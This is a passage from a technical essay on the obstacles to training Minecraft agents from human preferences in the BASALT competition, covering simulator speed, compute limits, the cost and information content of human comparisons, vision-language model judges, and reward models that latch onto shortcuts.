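Cloning also gives a team no reliable way to rank attempts, or even to choose between versions of the same policy. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020), who came fifth in an earlier Minecraft competition, found that their results varied significantly depending on when they stopped training. Baker and colleagues likewise found that the loss did not consistently track how well VPT played. BASALT teams had to choose the best version from videos, which amounts to making comparisons informally.

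A team could rank attempts by the probability the cloned policy assigns them, but this measures how typical an attempt is. Five minutes of ordinary walking could easily score higher than an attempt that includes an unusual and beautiful waterfall. Ryu and colleagues tested a related method, VIPER, which rewards an agent when a video model trained on demonstrations assigns its play a high probability. VIPER failed every attempt at all four tasks. It had no recorded actions to learn from, so the failure may have come from poor control of the game as well as from a poor reward.

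## Generating experience: simulator speed and compute budget

An agent that learns from its own attempts has to play the game, and Minecraft runs slowly. BASALT's computing limit came to one day per task, or 1,728,000 steps at the normal 20 environment steps a second. That is enough for 480 full-length attempts at finding a cave, or 120 at building a house. Running the game faster and in several copies allows more attempts, but probably still too few for ordinary reinforcement learning.

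### Why trial and error takes millions of steps

Behavioural cloning has a recorded action to imitate at every tick, whereas reinforcement learning has only a score, to which thousands of actions may have contributed. A typical reinforcement learning method runs the current policy, checks whether the reward after each action was higher or lower than expected, and makes that action more or less likely to match. Many other actions affect the same reward, so each of these comparisons is very noisy and only their average over many attempts is informative.

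Many methods also discard most of the experience they collect. On-policy methods need experience from the current policy, so the agent has to play again after each update. Baker and colleagues call this a major inefficiency and use an algorithm that reuses some of the data. Off-policy methods reuse more, learning from stored attempts by earlier versions of the policy.

Rare successes make the problem worse. Suppose a cloned agent makes a waterfall in 1% of its attempts. At normal speed, 288 five-minute attempts fit in a day, so about three would include a waterfall, and the agent would have to learn from what those three had in common.

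Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) report in *MineRL* that standard methods needed between 44 million and more than 200 million frames, or 200 to 900 hours of play, to reach human level on Atari games. Atari games are much simpler than Minecraft, but they also run much faster.

### How fast the simulators run

An Atari emulator imitates a 1970s console that drew simple flat images. MineRL, the software that connects agents to Minecraft, runs the full game. At every step, the game updates the blocks and animals around the player and draws the scene in three dimensions. It also generates new terrain as the player moves and usually a new world for each attempt, and the agent learns nothing while that world loads.

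Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, timed several simulators on one laptop, using random actions and including reset time. MineRL ran at about 57 steps a second and an Atari game at about 900. At those speeds, 44 million steps would take 14 hours on Atari and nine days in Minecraft.

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried to speed up MineRL by running copies of it in parallel on a powerful desktop computer. They doubled the number of copies until the machine ran out of memory. MineRL ran fastest with eight copies, which together produced 133 steps a second.

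| Simulator | Test | Steps per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL | One laptop | 57 | Küttler and colleagues |
| Atari (*Montezuma's Revenge*) | Same laptop | 900 | Küttler and colleagues |
| MineRL | Fast desktop, 8 copies | 133 | Matthews and colleagues |
| Crafter, a 2D game modelled on Minecraft | Same desktop, 1,024 copies | 1,580 | Matthews and colleagues |
| Craftax, a larger 2D game written for speed | Same desktop, 4,096 copies | 266,961 | Matthews and colleagues |

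Eight copies on the desktop were therefore only 2.3 times as fast as one on the laptop. The tests may have used different versions of MineRL, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that extra copies on one machine compete for the same processor and memory. The figure of 133 probably also overstates MineRL's speed relative to Crafter and Craftax. Matthews and colleagues could not get any learning algorithm to work with MineRL, so they timed it with random actions, whereas the Crafter and Craftax figures include training time.

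Memory limits how many copies can run at once. In tests on an ordinary desktop, *MineLand* (2024) measured 3.8 GB for one copy of MineRL 1.0. The 2022 retraining machine had 56 GB, enough for 14 copies if nothing else needed memory. Processor use averaged 6% but peaked at 78%, perhaps while the game was starting or generating terrain. Copies that load new worlds at the same time could therefore slow one another down.

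Reading recordings is far faster than playing. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) measured 68 steps a second for the MineRL simulator but 5,000 frames a second for loading MineRL's recorded demonstrations. At those rates, a program could read 26 million image-action pairs, the number in BEDD, in about an hour and a half. Playing that many steps would take 4.4 days, longer than the whole BASALT budget. Training a network on the recordings takes longer than reading them, but an agent that learns by playing also needs training time.

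### What the competition's limits allowed

The table shows how many full-length attempts fit into one day for one task. It assumes the game runs all day, which no team could have managed.

| Speed | Steps in a day | Cave attempts | Waterfall or pen attempts | House attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play (20 steps a second) | 1.7 million | 480 | 288 | 120 |
| One copy on a laptop (57) | 4.9 million | 1,370 | 820 | 340 |
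| Eight copies on a fast desktop (133) | 11.5 million | 3,190 | 1,920 | 800 |

Even the figure in the last row is only about a quarter of the lowest Atari figure. A team that spent all four days on one task could reach 46 million steps at that speed, but it would have no time left for the other three tasks.

In 2022 the retraining machine had 12 processor cores and one Nvidia K80, a graphics processor from 2014. The K80 had to do all the neural network work. It first had to clone the demonstrations, then choose the agent's actions during play, fit the reward model and train the policy. Cloning alone was a substantial job. Baker and colleagues used 16 much newer graphics processors for about six hours to clone their house-building recordings.

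Preference-based training also divides the day into rounds, because people need new attempts to compare for each new policy. Ten rounds in a day at normal speed would leave 48 cave attempts or 12 house attempts per round. The number could be higher, because agents can end an attempt early and the average human cave attempt took only a minute. But an agent that has not learned the task will often use the full time limit.

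These limits applied to the final retraining, not to the months of development before it. According to Shah and colleagues, teams in 2021 submitted their trained agents and training code, and the organisers reran the code for the top entries to check that it produced similar behaviour. A team could therefore experiment for as long as its own hardware allowed. The organisers offered $500 computing grants to teams that lacked hardware, and gave them to 26 of the 27 applicants.

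A team could not train for weeks and upload the result as a starting point. According to Milani and colleagues, the 2022 rules limited a submission to 30 MB of data and public models beyond what the organisers supplied. That is enough for about 7.5 million parameters at four bytes each. Even the reduced version of VPT that Baker and colleagues used for reinforcement learning has 248 million. A team that reached the final risked disqualification if its method did not work from the supplied materials within four days.

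In 2022 the organisers retrained only the finalists' agents. KAIROS and KABasalt ranked ninth and eleventh among the teams on the leaderboard, so the organisers may never have retrained theirs, but both teams still had to plan for it. Each full practice run of the training would have taken up to four days, which left little time to try different settings.

Limited simulator speed and compute favoured methods that learn more from each step. KAIROS used an off-policy method, so its agent could learn from earlier attempts as well as new ones. KABasalt was still adding support for off-policy methods when Milani and colleagues wrote their report. This suggests that its competition version used an on-policy method, which learns less from each step.

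An agent can still learn through play in a slow simulator. In 2021, obsidian's agent had to fit its practice into the same four days, and Ryu and colleagues' Mirror used only five hours of game time, or 360,000 steps at normal speed. But both systems used play to get better at imitating people, so they didn't have to wait for a rare success or a person's verdict. These examples don't show whether a similar amount of play is enough to learn from comparisons, and the competition reports don't give the number of steps KAIROS or KABasalt used.

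### The 2019 experiments with a known reward

Guss and colleagues tested reinforcement learning in Minecraft with about this much experience and an exact reward. They gave each method 1,500 attempts, or about 12 million frames, which takes close to one day at 133 steps a second. In the tree-chopping task, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns a point for each unit of wood, up to 64. In the navigation task, it has to reach a goal about 64 blocks away using a compass. The sparse-reward version of this task rewards the agent only on arrival, while the dense-reward version also rewards progress towards the goal.

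Cloning was compared with three reinforcement learning methods. DQN learns Q-values, as obsidian's agent does, but from the game's reward. Pretrained DQN does the same but starts from human demonstrations. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts the action probabilities directly.

| Method | Tree chopping | Navigation, sparse reward | Navigation, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.73 | 0.00 | 55.59 |
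| A2C | 2.61 | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| Pretrained DQN | 4.16 | 6.00 | 94.96 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.23 | 5.57 |
| Random actions | 3.81 | 1.00 | −4.37 |
| Human | 64.00 | 100.00 | 164.00 |

On tree chopping, DQN did no better than random actions after 12 million frames of practice, while behavioural cloning collected about 44 units of wood. The reward was perfectly accurate, so a faulty reward can't explain the failure. Guss and colleagues suspect that much of the difficulty is linking actions to consequences that come much later. They had already simplified the problem by reducing Minecraft's thousands of action combinations to ten.

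The ranking reversed on dense navigation, where DQN scored ten times as much as cloning and pretrained DQN 17 times as much. The dense reward indicated at almost every step whether the agent was getting closer, so even a short stretch of play was informative. This is encouraging for preference-based learning, because a reward model also scores every frame. A few million steps might be enough if those scores rose steadily as an agent picked up its bucket, found a ledge and aimed, but the problem would look more like sparse navigation if they rose only once water was flowing.

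Each learning method's score is the average over its best 100 consecutive attempts, which somewhat overstates its performance. Cloning's tree-chopping score also varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 31. But cloning led the other methods by so much on that task that neither point changes the conclusion. The 2019 agents were much weaker than VPT, so we can't infer from these results how well a team starting from VPT would have done in 2022.

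### What reinforcement learning added to VPT

Baker and colleagues started from VPT and had far more computing power. They wanted the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes. They wrote the reward function by hand, giving the agent a reward for each item needed along the way, from logs and planks to iron and diamonds, with larger rewards for later stages.

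Training took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, most of which ran Minecraft. The agent played about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or 16.8 billion frames, which is 27 years of play at normal speed. A computer that produced 133 frames a second would need four years to generate that many.

The CPU count also gives a lower estimate of how many steps BASALT's budget allows. Baker and colleagues' system produced about 0.57 steps a second per CPU. Twelve CPUs at that rate would produce about 600,000 steps a day, or roughly 160 cave attempts. This is probably too low, because a system as large as theirs has overheads that a single machine doesn't. But it shows how much slower the simulator can be when running a large policy than when running a random agent.

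The best agent crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its games, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal. It did better than the players at earlier stages, making an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games against their 57% and finding diamonds in almost 20% against their 15%. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning can therefore reach human level on parts of a long Minecraft task, given an accurate reward and billions of steps.

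The starting policy mattered a lot. When Baker and colleagues ran the same training from a randomly initialised network, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step. Getting one log takes about 60 consecutive ticks of attacking a tree. A policy that attacks with probability one half at each tick has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance (about one in a billion billion) of doing this from a given starting point.

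*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) had earlier avoided this problem by repeating most actions for four ticks, so the agent made a new choice every fifth of a second. Sixty ticks then take 15 decisions, and the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 33,000. This makes exploration easier but doesn't make Minecraft any faster, because the game still has to simulate every tick.

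An agent trained with reinforcement learning from the general VPT policy reached a reward of about 13 and learned to make furnaces, but not to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think the starting policy smelted iron too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. When they trained the policy to imitate videos of the early game before applying reinforcement learning, the reward rose to 25.

They also had to stop the agent from forgetting what it had learned by imitation. A policy that is learning to chop trees can lose the ability to use a furnace long before it has the materials to need one. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

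penalty = ρ · KL(π₀, π)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy being trained, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their action probabilities differ. The weight ρ starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds, ending near 0.03. This keeps the agent close to human behaviour at first and lets it move further away later. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, and the agent obtained only the four items it could already get before training.

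Learning to make a waterfall may need fewer than 16.8 billion frames, since the task takes a person 84 seconds and VPT could already walk to a suitable place. But the comparison does suggest that a preference-based team lacked compute. Baker and colleagues used 8.2 million CPU-hours for one task, while one day on the BASALT machine provides 288.

### What has changed since 2022

Some of the obstacles were missing software, most of which now exists. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MineStudio* that OpenAI never released VPT's reinforcement learning code, which made the results hard to reproduce. Their package includes a tested version of the method, with the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and can handle Minecraft's frequent instability. In 2022, KABasalt had to write much of the equivalent code itself. MineStudio also speeds up rendering, but Cai and colleagues give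 no measurements, so it's unclear how much this narrows the speed gap with Atari.

Researchers can also switch to a simpler game. Craftax would produce a billion steps in about an hour, against 87 days for MineRL at its best measured speed. *CrafterDojo* (2025) used a fast version of Crafter to train expert agents in about ten hours on a single graphics processor, and they scored nearly twice as high as people. Those experts read the game's internal state instead of the screen, and the game has no 3D view to judge. It is therefore useful for testing a training method with little compute, but not for teaching an agent what makes a waterfall beautiful. Speed alone also isn't always enough. In the full version of Craftax, Matthews and colleagues found that going from one billion to ten billion steps barely improved their best agent.

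*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained without interacting with the live game. A network called a world model learns from recorded play to predict what the screen will show after each action, and the policy practises inside these predictions. The agent found diamonds in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, but it did better than agents trained by behavioural cloning. This approach avoids running Minecraft during training but requires training and running a large video model. That model must also correctly predict the result of whatever the agent tries, such as pouring water over an unfamiliar ledge.

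CrossAgent, also called CrossHA, still plays the real game but needs far fewer interactions. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already understood images and text. They trained it on Minecraft recordings and then on 30 tasks by trial and error, using eight modern GPUs. The last stage had over 80 rounds of more than 6,400 interactions each, for a total of more than half a million. One interaction can be a high-level command that lasts for several ticks, so this total isn't directly comparable with VPT's 16.8 billion frames, but the reduction is still very large.

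The training method compares several attempts at the same task. If r is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a small penalty for long outputs. He and colleagues used groups of four attempts. If only one succeeds, its positive advantage is three times as large as each failure's negative advantage. If all four fail, the success reward provides no training signal.

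This is why a good starting policy saves so much play. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time produces a group with both successes and failures only 4% of the time. The cloned BASALT agent succeeded on caves 27% of the time in Ryu and colleagues' tests, and at that rate 71% of groups would contain both. It never succeeded on the other three tasks, so most groups there would have been useless.

CrossAgent's success rate averaged 54.6% across more than 800 tasks, compared with 31.5% for OpenHA, an earlier agent that also combined several kinds of action but did not use reinforcement learning to learn when to use each. However, CrossAgent succeeded at least once on 58.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.8% for OpenHA, so it improved on OpenHA in reliability more than in the range of tasks it could do. The two agents also differ in ways other than reinforcement learning.

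When the starting policy is this capable, the number of game steps is not necessarily still the main obstacle, although eight modern GPUs are far more than BASALT allowed. But these systems learned tasks whose success a program can check, such as mining a block, crafting an item or killing an animal. Generating experience faster would give a BASALT team more waterfalls to choose from, but someone would still have to judge which were good.

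## Asking people to compare attempts: what each answer costs and tells

A BASALT team could use at most ten hours of human feedback, or two and a half hours per task if it divided the time evenly. That is enough for about 1,800 comparisons of short clips per task, and some agents had beaten imitation on Atari games with fewer. But a clip of one or two seconds rarely shows whether a house is any good, and watching whole attempts takes so long that a team would get at most about 30 answers per task.

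### The experiments behind the expectations

Christiano and colleagues tested learning from comparisons on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Every task had a score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to check the results. Contractors usually took three to five seconds to compare two clips. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers, less than an hour's work, did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score.

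Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers (about five hours' work) and 50 million agent steps, the agents improved substantially on most games but often fell short of agents trained on the score. In the racing game Enduro they did better than the score-trained agents, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Agents trained on human answers often did only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from a program that read the true score.

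Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations and used between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons per game, again with 50 million agent steps. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation in seven of nine games. However, a program that read the score gave most of the answers. When contractors answered instead, the agents did clearly worse in three games. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive.

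These figures made BASALT look feasible. If a human answer is worth 40% less than a perfect one, 1,800 human answers equal 1,080 perfect ones, close to the smallest number that Ibarz and colleagues tried. The hardware was also similar, since Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent in about a day on 16 CPUs and one K80, the same graphics processor that BASALT used.

But on Atari, a day was long enough for 50 million agent steps, each covering four frames of the game. Minecraft runs far too slowly for that. Imitation was also easier to beat on Atari, since it does badly on most of the games, whereas BASALT teams in 2022 had to improve on a cloned version of VPT. Waiting for people's answers also slows training. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors answered in batches about every six hours, and at that pace a full training run would take about ten days, while BASALT allowed four days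 for all four tasks.

### Whether Atari gives away the goal

The BASALT organisers doubted that success on Atari would carry over to tasks like theirs. Shah and colleagues point out that in many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, which ends the game, so an agent can score well just by staying alive and looking for new situations. They cite research in which agents motivated only by curiosity scored well without any reward from the game. They also cite an experiment in which a simulated hopping robot received the same reward at every step and still reached about a third of an expert's score, because it earned more by staying upright for longer.

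Christiano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They blacked out the score on the screen and did not tell the agent when it lost a life or a game ended. Ibarz and colleagues did the same, and this seems to have mattered in the submarine game Seaquest, where their agent never learned to come up for air, a failure they attribute to the missing signals. But the game still restarted once the agent had lost all its lives, so it could see later parts of the game only by playing well.

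Atari clips are probably also easier to judge. In a shooting game, something clearly good or bad happens every few seconds, and the contractors only had to choose the clip where better things happened. A Minecraft agent can walk across grass for five minutes without doing anything a judge could call better or worse.

### What ten hours buys

In the table, a team is assumed to spend 150 minutes on each task. For the first two columns of figures, a judge is assumed to watch two full-length attempts one after the other. The last two columns use the average time per answer in the 2022 evaluation, calculated from Milani and colleagues' totals for each task.

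| Task | Two full attempts | Answers in 150 minutes | Average time per answer in 2022 | Answers in 150 minutes at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 6 minutes | 25 | 5.0 minutes | 30 |
| Make a waterfall | 10 minutes | 15 | 4.9 minutes | 30 |
| Pen animals | 10 minutes | 15 | 5.3 minutes | 28 |
| Build a village house | 24 minutes | 6 | 6.2 minutes | 24 |

The 2022 judges watched the two videos side by side, which saves time, but they also had to answer extra questions and write down their reasons. They took only 6.2 minutes to compare a pair of houses, so many attempts must have ended early or the judges must have skipped ahead. Even at this faster rate, a team would get at most about 30 answers per task. The organisers used 273 hours of human time to rank the finished agents, 27 times as much as a team could use to train its own.

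Short clips allow far more comparisons. If each comparison takes five seconds, 150 minutes is enough for 1,800. But a full-length house attempt contains over 400 clips of 1.7 seconds, the length used on Atari, and most of them show a few blocks or a stretch of path. In the waterfall task, suppose the agent pours its water once in every five-minute attempt. If the team picks clips at random, only about one pair in 90 will include that moment, or about 20 of the 1,800. If the agent pours in one attempt out of ten, the number falls to two. The finished waterfall would appear in more clips, but only if the agent stayed nearby and looked at it.

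These figures are limits rather than a record of what teams did. Milani and colleagues don't report how many comparisons KAIROS collected in 2022 or how long its videos were.

### How much one answer tells

An answer is more informative when it is harder to predict. If p is the probability that the judge will prefer attempt A, the answer contains on average

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

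bits. This is greatest when p is 0.5, where it equals one bit, so a forced choice between two attempts can never give more than that. If the reward model already predicts the answer with 82% confidence, the judge adds 0.68 bits. At 95% confidence, the judge adds only 0.29.

Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of their contractors' answers, which lowers the maximum information in each answer to between 0.53 and 0.71 bits. They assume a rate of 750 answers an hour, so an hour of work gives at most about 400 to 540 bits, which agrees with their own estimate of a few hundred.

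Comparing whole attempts gives far fewer bits. Even if every answer is correct, 25 answers are only enough to rank ten attempts, and six are enough to rank four. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the attempts are. Ibarz and colleagues note that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100.

Answers are least useful when both attempts are poor. If neither agent made a waterfall, a judge will often call a draw, and the reward model learns only that the two failures are about equally bad. Christiano and colleagues consider draws informative as long as they are not too common. But Ibarz and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, many pairs contained no points, which made it harder to learn from comparisons.

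In the 2022 judging, between 28% and 44% of comparisons were draws, depending on the task, which suggests that BASALT had this problem too. These rates are only a rough guide, because a draw can also mean that both attempts were good, and because the judges compared a wide mix of players. Draws would probably be more common during training, when both attempts usually come from the same policy or from slightly different versions of it.

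Differences between the two worlds can also distort the comparison. If one agent starts beside a cave and the other on an empty plain, the judge may prefer the first attempt even though the second agent searched more sensibly. The reward model then learns to give a lucky start a high score. Christiano and colleagues had this problem with clips that began in different situations, and told contractors to ignore how the agent had got there. That instruction works when a clip shows a ship being shot down, but the landscape is harder to ignore when the task is to frame a beautiful view.

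Demonstrations give much more data than comparisons for the same amount of human time. They record 20 actions a second, so 150 minutes contain 180,000 labelled actions. At the average speed of the BEDD players, that is enough time to record 150 cave attempts or 23 complete houses. In the same time, people could make only 6 to 24 comparisons between pairs of bad houses.

Counting actions exaggerates the advantage of demonstrations, because a player who holds down the forward key for three seconds adds 60 labels but hardly any information. Comparisons also give feedback on the agent's own mistakes, which demonstrations don't. Still, Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, including the time spent recording them.

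### Getting more from the same hours

The evidence favours short clips, at least for simple tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame. Very short clips wasted time because people needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

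One compromise in Minecraft would be to show judges only the end of each attempt. The last few seconds usually reveal whether the agent is inside a cave or looking at a waterfall, and a judge could compare two endings almost as quickly as two Atari clips. But the judge couldn't tell whether the agent made the waterfall itself or harmed a village on the way. The reward model would also learn little about the earlier steps, though the 1,800 answers would at least be about the result.

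The Atari evidence on choosing informative pairs is discouraging. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people those on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement and slowed the training of the reward model.

Picking clips around right-clicks is a simpler rule that might work better in Minecraft, where the main problem is that most clips show nothing relevant. Human players right-click about 20 to 40 times in a waterfall attempt, and one of those clicks pours the water. If an agent clicks about as often, one in 20 to 40 of the picked clips would show the pouring, instead of one in 176. The warning against rewarding clicks doesn't apply here, because the clicks only determine which clips people see.

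Giving both attempts the same starting world removes much of the luck. The organisers did this throughout their judging, and a team could do the same by generating both worlds from the same seed, the number that determines a Minecraft landscape. The two attempts will still diverge after a few seconds, and the team will see fewer worlds for the same number of answers. Neither competition report measures how much a shared world helps.

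A judge can also answer several questions after watching a pair once. The 2022 judges, for example, said which player was better overall, which was more human-like and which did less harm to the village. Their 3,049 viewings produced 27,905 answers, or about nine per viewing. Milani and colleagues suggest training reward models on these answers, but the 2022 teams couldn't, because the organisers collected them after the submission deadline.

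Another option is to have people mark the moments in a single attempt when things get better or worse, as DeepMind researchers did in a simulated playhouse. Each mark works as a comparison between what came just before it and what came just after, in the same world. In 150 minutes, a person could watch 12 full-length house attempts. Five marks in each would give 60 comparisons, while watching the same videos in pairs would give six.

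Two recent systems use similar information but get it from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) has the model compare two short videos of a robot and rate how important each frame is. The reward model is trained to match both the preferences and the ratings, so it doesn't have to infer from the preferences alone which frames mattered. CoRe learned faster than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks, but it also uses a reward function written by a language model, so the improvement can't be credited to the frame ratings alone.

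Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested a related idea in Minecraft. Their agent receives a score for its current view, plus a reward when that view looks closer to the goal than the view a few steps earlier. It succeeded in 52% to 95% of attempts at four tasks, such as milking a cow and fighting a spider, while an earlier method that used only the score for a single view succeeded in 29% to 53%. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts, using the best version of the agent from each training run. These tasks also have a clear end, so success is easier to judge than it is when building a house.

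### Replacing people with vision-language models

If a model can answer as well as a person, the ten-hour limit stops mattering. Two tests in Minecraft are fairly encouraging. In one, *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023; published version 2025) had GPT-4o write a list of criteria and then score attempts against it, using one frame in every 30. Expert players compared the same videos in pairs. On 236 pairs, GPT-4o's choice of the better attempt earned an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 84 out of 100. The score was 85 on building tasks but only 62 on crafting, where small details matter. GPT-4o was also 8.1 times cheaper than people and 4.8 times faster.

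This test left out every pair that the players had called a tie or equally bad. An early BASALT agent would produce those pairs most often, so 84 is probably too high an estimate for training.

Chen and colleagues compared single images instead of videos because they consider models less reliable with video. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the correct image in 76% to 82% of cases on their four Minecraft tasks. Most of the other models did considerably worse, and one scored at or near 50%, the level of guessing, on all four tasks.

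Results outside Minecraft vary more. *BrowserArena* (2025) asked models to compare two agents doing tasks on the web, with ties allowed. GPT-4o agreed with people 68% of the time when it had a written log and moving images of the screen. Agreement rose to 79% with the log alone and fell to 48% with the images alone. The test used only 25 tasks, but the result is a bad sign for using models as judges in BASALT, where judges have only the video.

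Newer models seem better at judging gameplay videos. *PlaySuite* (2026) had six people and several models rate an agent's progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, was within one level of a human rater in 90.4% of comparisons, and two human raters were that close in 93.0%. A larger model from another family was that close in only 77.3%. The measure is lenient, since two people choosing levels at random would be within one level 52% of the time.

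Random mistakes by a model would not be a serious problem. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time gives at most 0.28 bits per answer, about half as much as a person who is wrong 10% of the time. A team would therefore need about twice as many answers, which a model can easily supply.

Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones, because extra answers don't cancel them out. If a model always prefers the image with more water in it, the agent will learn to look at water, however many answers it is trained on. Questions of taste may be especially risky. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.63 for creativity, compared with 0.78 for progress on the task. People also agreed less with one another about creativity (0.69, against 0.83 for progress), so part of the gap comes from the question rather than the model.

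None of these judges was available to the BASALT teams. The 30 MB limit on outside data and models would also have excluded them in 2022.

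## Fitting a reward model to video frames

In 2021, the NotYourRL team fitted a reward model to its comparisons, and the model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks. But training on the model's scores did not visibly improve the agent. The most likely explanation is that a model could predict most of the team's automatic labels by recognising who was playing, which doesn't help to tell a good attempt by the agent from a bad one.

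### NotYourRL's experiment

The team adapted the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues. According to Shah and colleagues, the team first trained its agent to imitate the demonstrations. It then repeatedly collected preferences, fitted the reward model, trained the agent on the model's scores and ran the agent to get new clips. The agent chose actions with a Q-network, which estimates the future reward expected from each action. The reward model was a convolutional network, which detects small visual patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones.

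In the Atari version, the imitation step minimises this loss for each recorded action:

loss = maxₐ [Q(o, a) + m(a)] − Q(o, a*)

Here o is the image, a* is the human's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. The loss is zero when the Q-value of the human's action is at least 1 higher than that of every other action. If the human's action has a Q-value of 3.0 and the best alternative has 2.4, the loss is 2.4 + 1 − 3.0 = 0.4.

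Training on the reward model's scores, in its simplest form, moves the Q-value of each action in the stored experience towards

target = r̂(o) + γ maxₐ Q(o′, a)

where r̂(o) is the reward model's score, o′ is the next image and γ is the discount on future reward. The stored experience includes both human and agent play, and the method can give priority to the human part.

The team ran short of time, so it replaced human judges with three rules:

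- A human clip beats an agent clip.
- An agent clip beats a clip of a policy that acts at random.
- A clip from later in an attempt beats one from earlier, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

Ibarz and colleagues had also labelled human clips as better than agent clips, but they added at most 1,000 such labels, all for clips from the agent's initial play, to as many as 6,800 comparisons that a person or a program judged individually. The extra labels helped in three games where exploration is difficult and made little difference in most others. They hurt performance in Breakout because the human demonstrations were poor. These results give little reason to expect that labelling by rule alone would be enough.

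Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad examples were different enough for the model to tell apart, but carried too little information about the task. They also think real human feedback would most likely have made the reward model more useful, though they never tested this. Their view is plausible because a judge comparing two agent clips can't base the choice on who is playing.

### How a model can be 83% accurate and useless

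For example, suppose each rule supplies a third of the pairs, and the reward model has learned only to recognise who is playing. It gives every human clip 4 points, every agent clip 0 and every random clip −4. It then gets all the human-against-agent and agent-against-random pairs right. It has to guess which of two clips came later, so it gets half of those pairs right. Its accuracy is (100 + 100 + 50) / 3, or about 83%.

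This model scores an attempt 0 whether the agent makes a waterfall or walks into a lake, so training on its scores does not reinforce either behaviour.

Shah and colleagues don't give the real proportions or the accuracy for each rule, so the example shows only that the two findings are compatible. Even a model that got every label right might not rank the agent's attempts correctly, because none of the rules covers two agent clips from the same stage of different attempts, one with a waterfall and one without. The rule about later clips also produces wrong labels. If the agent falls into a pit after a minute and stays there, the rule labels a clip from the pit as better than an earlier clip of the agent walking towards a good ledge.

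The model could still learn about waterfalls indirectly, because human clips contain them and random clips don't. But if a waterfall is on screen for only the last 20 seconds of an 84-second human attempt, fewer than a quarter of the human clips show one. If people also turn their view more smoothly than the agent does, that difference appears in nearly all their clips, so it predicts the labels much better.

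*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) tested a reward that depends only on who is acting. The researchers gave a simulated robot arm a reward of 1 for every human frame and 0 for every frame of its own. It learned to lift a block, but earned only about half as much as with their best method. It probably learned this much because it also trained on the human recordings, where the reward of 1 encouraged imitation. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the scene, it made no progress. NotYourRL's agent had already imitated the demonstrations before it received any reward, so it had even less to learn from a reward of this kind.

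Low accuracy can be just as misleading, because a reward model that misjudges many comparisons can still train a good agent. In the racing game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' reward model had a loss more than four times the lowest possible. The game awards points continuously, so many pairs of clips differed by a single point, and the model could not distinguish them. But it did learn to penalise crashes, which matter much more than single points. Its scores correlated closely with the game's, and the agent outplayed the human demonstrator.

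### Shortcuts in the image

Ibarz and colleagues point out that labelling human clips as better than agent clips is closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning. In that method, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

Żołna and colleagues found that discriminators often rely on irrelevant details. In the task with two extra blocks, their discriminator memorised where the blocks started in all 100 human demonstrations, and it classified new human recordings as the agent's. They explain that the problem gets worse as the agent improves, because irrelevant details are the only differences left once its behaviour looks like a person's.

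*SeMAIL* (2023) reports a similar failure with a simulated cheetah, where the expert's and the agent's videos had different backgrounds. A standard discriminator put the probability that the agent's behaviour was the expert's near zero, so the agent got almost no positive signal however it ran.

Minecraft offers plenty of shortcuts like these:

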